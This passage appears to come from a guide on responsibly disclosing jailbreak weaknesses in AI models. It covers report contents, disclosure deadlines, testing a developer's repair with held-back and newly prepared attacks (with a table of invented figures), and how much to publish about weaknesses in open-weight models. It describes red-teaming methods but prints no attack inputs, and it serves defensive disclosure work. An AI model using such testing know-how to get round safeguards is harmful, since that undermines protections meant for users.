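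The researcher should avoid signing a nondisclosure agreement before sending these reports. If A accepts jailbreak reports only through a confidential bounty program, joining it first might prevent the researcher from warning B. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the current agreements unclear on this point. The researcher could ask A for written permission to tell other affected companies, or give up the reward and contact A's safety team directly.

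Each report should identify the model, its version, the country, and whether the researcher used a website or another route. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details. The report should also give the number of attempts and successes and enough examples to reproduce the problem, with dangerous details removed from the model's answers. An interpretability researcher can add the location of the weakness in the open-weight model and evidence that interfering with it causes the failure, which most jailbreak reports lack. A and B can then look for a similar mechanism in their own models, which the researcher cannot inspect.

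The researcher should also state a planned publication date. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a weakness is already public or soon will be, but only two of the existing reporting systems collect this information.

A deadline of about 60 days would be reasonable for A and B. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the nonprofit evaluator adopted in August 2026, usually allows 60 days for serious weaknesses in publicly available systems. Transluce may agree to wait longer for a developer making a good-faith effort. Anthropic built its new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks, so 60 days should often be enough to build a filter, though perhaps not to retrain the model. If a company has not replied after 15 days, the researcher could ask CERT/CC to help, as Anthropic does with software.

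### Checking the repair

A company that receives examples of an attack may block only those examples. Transluce therefore sometimes keeps back part of its test set. Suppose the researcher has 200 harmful test requests, sends A the attacks on 100 of them and keeps the other 100. After A announces a repair, the researcher repeats the tests, with these invented results:

| Test of service A, out of 100 requests | Before the repair | After the repair |
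|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent to A that succeed | 60 | 0 |
| Attacks held back that succeed | 60 | 9 |
| Newly prepared attacks that succeed | 60 | 30 |
| Harmless but risky-sounding requests answered | 95 | 90 |

The repair works on the attacks A had seen (first row) and on most of those it had not (second row). After the repair, the researcher used the same method to prepare new inputs, as an attacker would, and these still succeeded at half the original rate (third row). The underlying cause is therefore probably still there, even though the first row alone would suggest that A had solved the problem. The last row shows how much worse the repair made the model for ordinary users.

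Even 100 failed attempts would not prove that the weakness was gone. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 times in a row. To rule out a 1% success rate with similar confidence, the researcher would need about 300 failures in a row.

The researcher should ask A for permission before running these tests, because sending so many harmful requests could get the account closed. The researcher should also date the results, because Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model often cannot tell which version they are using, so an unrelated update might explain a change in the results. A can examine the model's internals to see whether the mechanism still has the same effect, and could share the result even if it kept the details private.

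### What to publish without a complete repair

Suppose that on day 60, A has the partial repair in the table, B has not replied, and copies of the open-weight model are still in circulation. The researcher could publish that the weakness exists, its approximate success rate, the dates of the reports and the companies' responses. Customers could then ask B what it is doing, and companies that run the open-weight model could add filters. The attack inputs and the code should stay private.

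Withholding inputs and code may not be enough for an interpretability finding, because a skilled reader who learned which layer and components to examine could probably work out the rest. The researcher should therefore also withhold the weakness's location at first and offer it privately to developers and auditors who can use it for defense.

The researcher need not withhold the details forever just because nobody can recall published weights. Someone who only wants the copy to stop refusing can fine-tune it, and the details would add little to that. They would be more useful to attackers who use the copy to prepare inputs for B or for other products built on the same model. Once those services have effective protection, the researcher has much less reason to withhold the details, even though the copies still have the weakness.

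Transluce's policy allows it to withhold details that would mainly benefit malicious actors, especially when the weakness is in an open-weight model that nobody can feasibly patch. Withholding them would be the better choice if the weakness let people with a copy of the model do something they couldn't do by fine-tuning it, such as recover dangerous knowledge that no other method had recovered.

### Deadlines and longer secrecy

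Without a deadline, a company can leave a weakness unrepaired while its customers know nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging a report, because the record could later help someone prove negligence. They also warn that researchers who lose patience may publish everything at once. A limited period of secrecy gives researchers a reason to cooperate.

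One argument for longer secrecy is that a model's developer may not be able to finish a repair before the deadline. Publishing the details on day 60 would then expose users without protecting them. The researchers who studied cipher attacks withheld their findings to give companies more time, because they said such weaknesses are complex to fix.

In the example, a long delay might do little to protect B, because attackers could rediscover the weakness by studying the open-weight model. An auditor who finds a weakness through privileged access to a private model has a better reason to wait, because few outsiders could repeat the work unless someone stole the weights.

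Researchers differ in whether they notify developers before publishing. At least six weeks before it published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute notified the two companies whose systems it had tested. Both companies reproduced the attack and began work on defenses, and the institute left the attack inputs, the code and much of the algorithm out of the paper. *ADVERSA* (2026) also describes jailbreaks of commercial models, but its author notified no company because the methods were already widely known. No one seems to have published a count of how often jailbreak researchers notify developers.

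Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise for bounty programs in which researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. Companies would still face most of the pressure that a deadline creates, since they could no longer hide a weakness indefinitely. For interpretability findings, the confidentiality agreement would also have to cover the location of the weakness and set a date for reviewing whether secrecy still protects any service.
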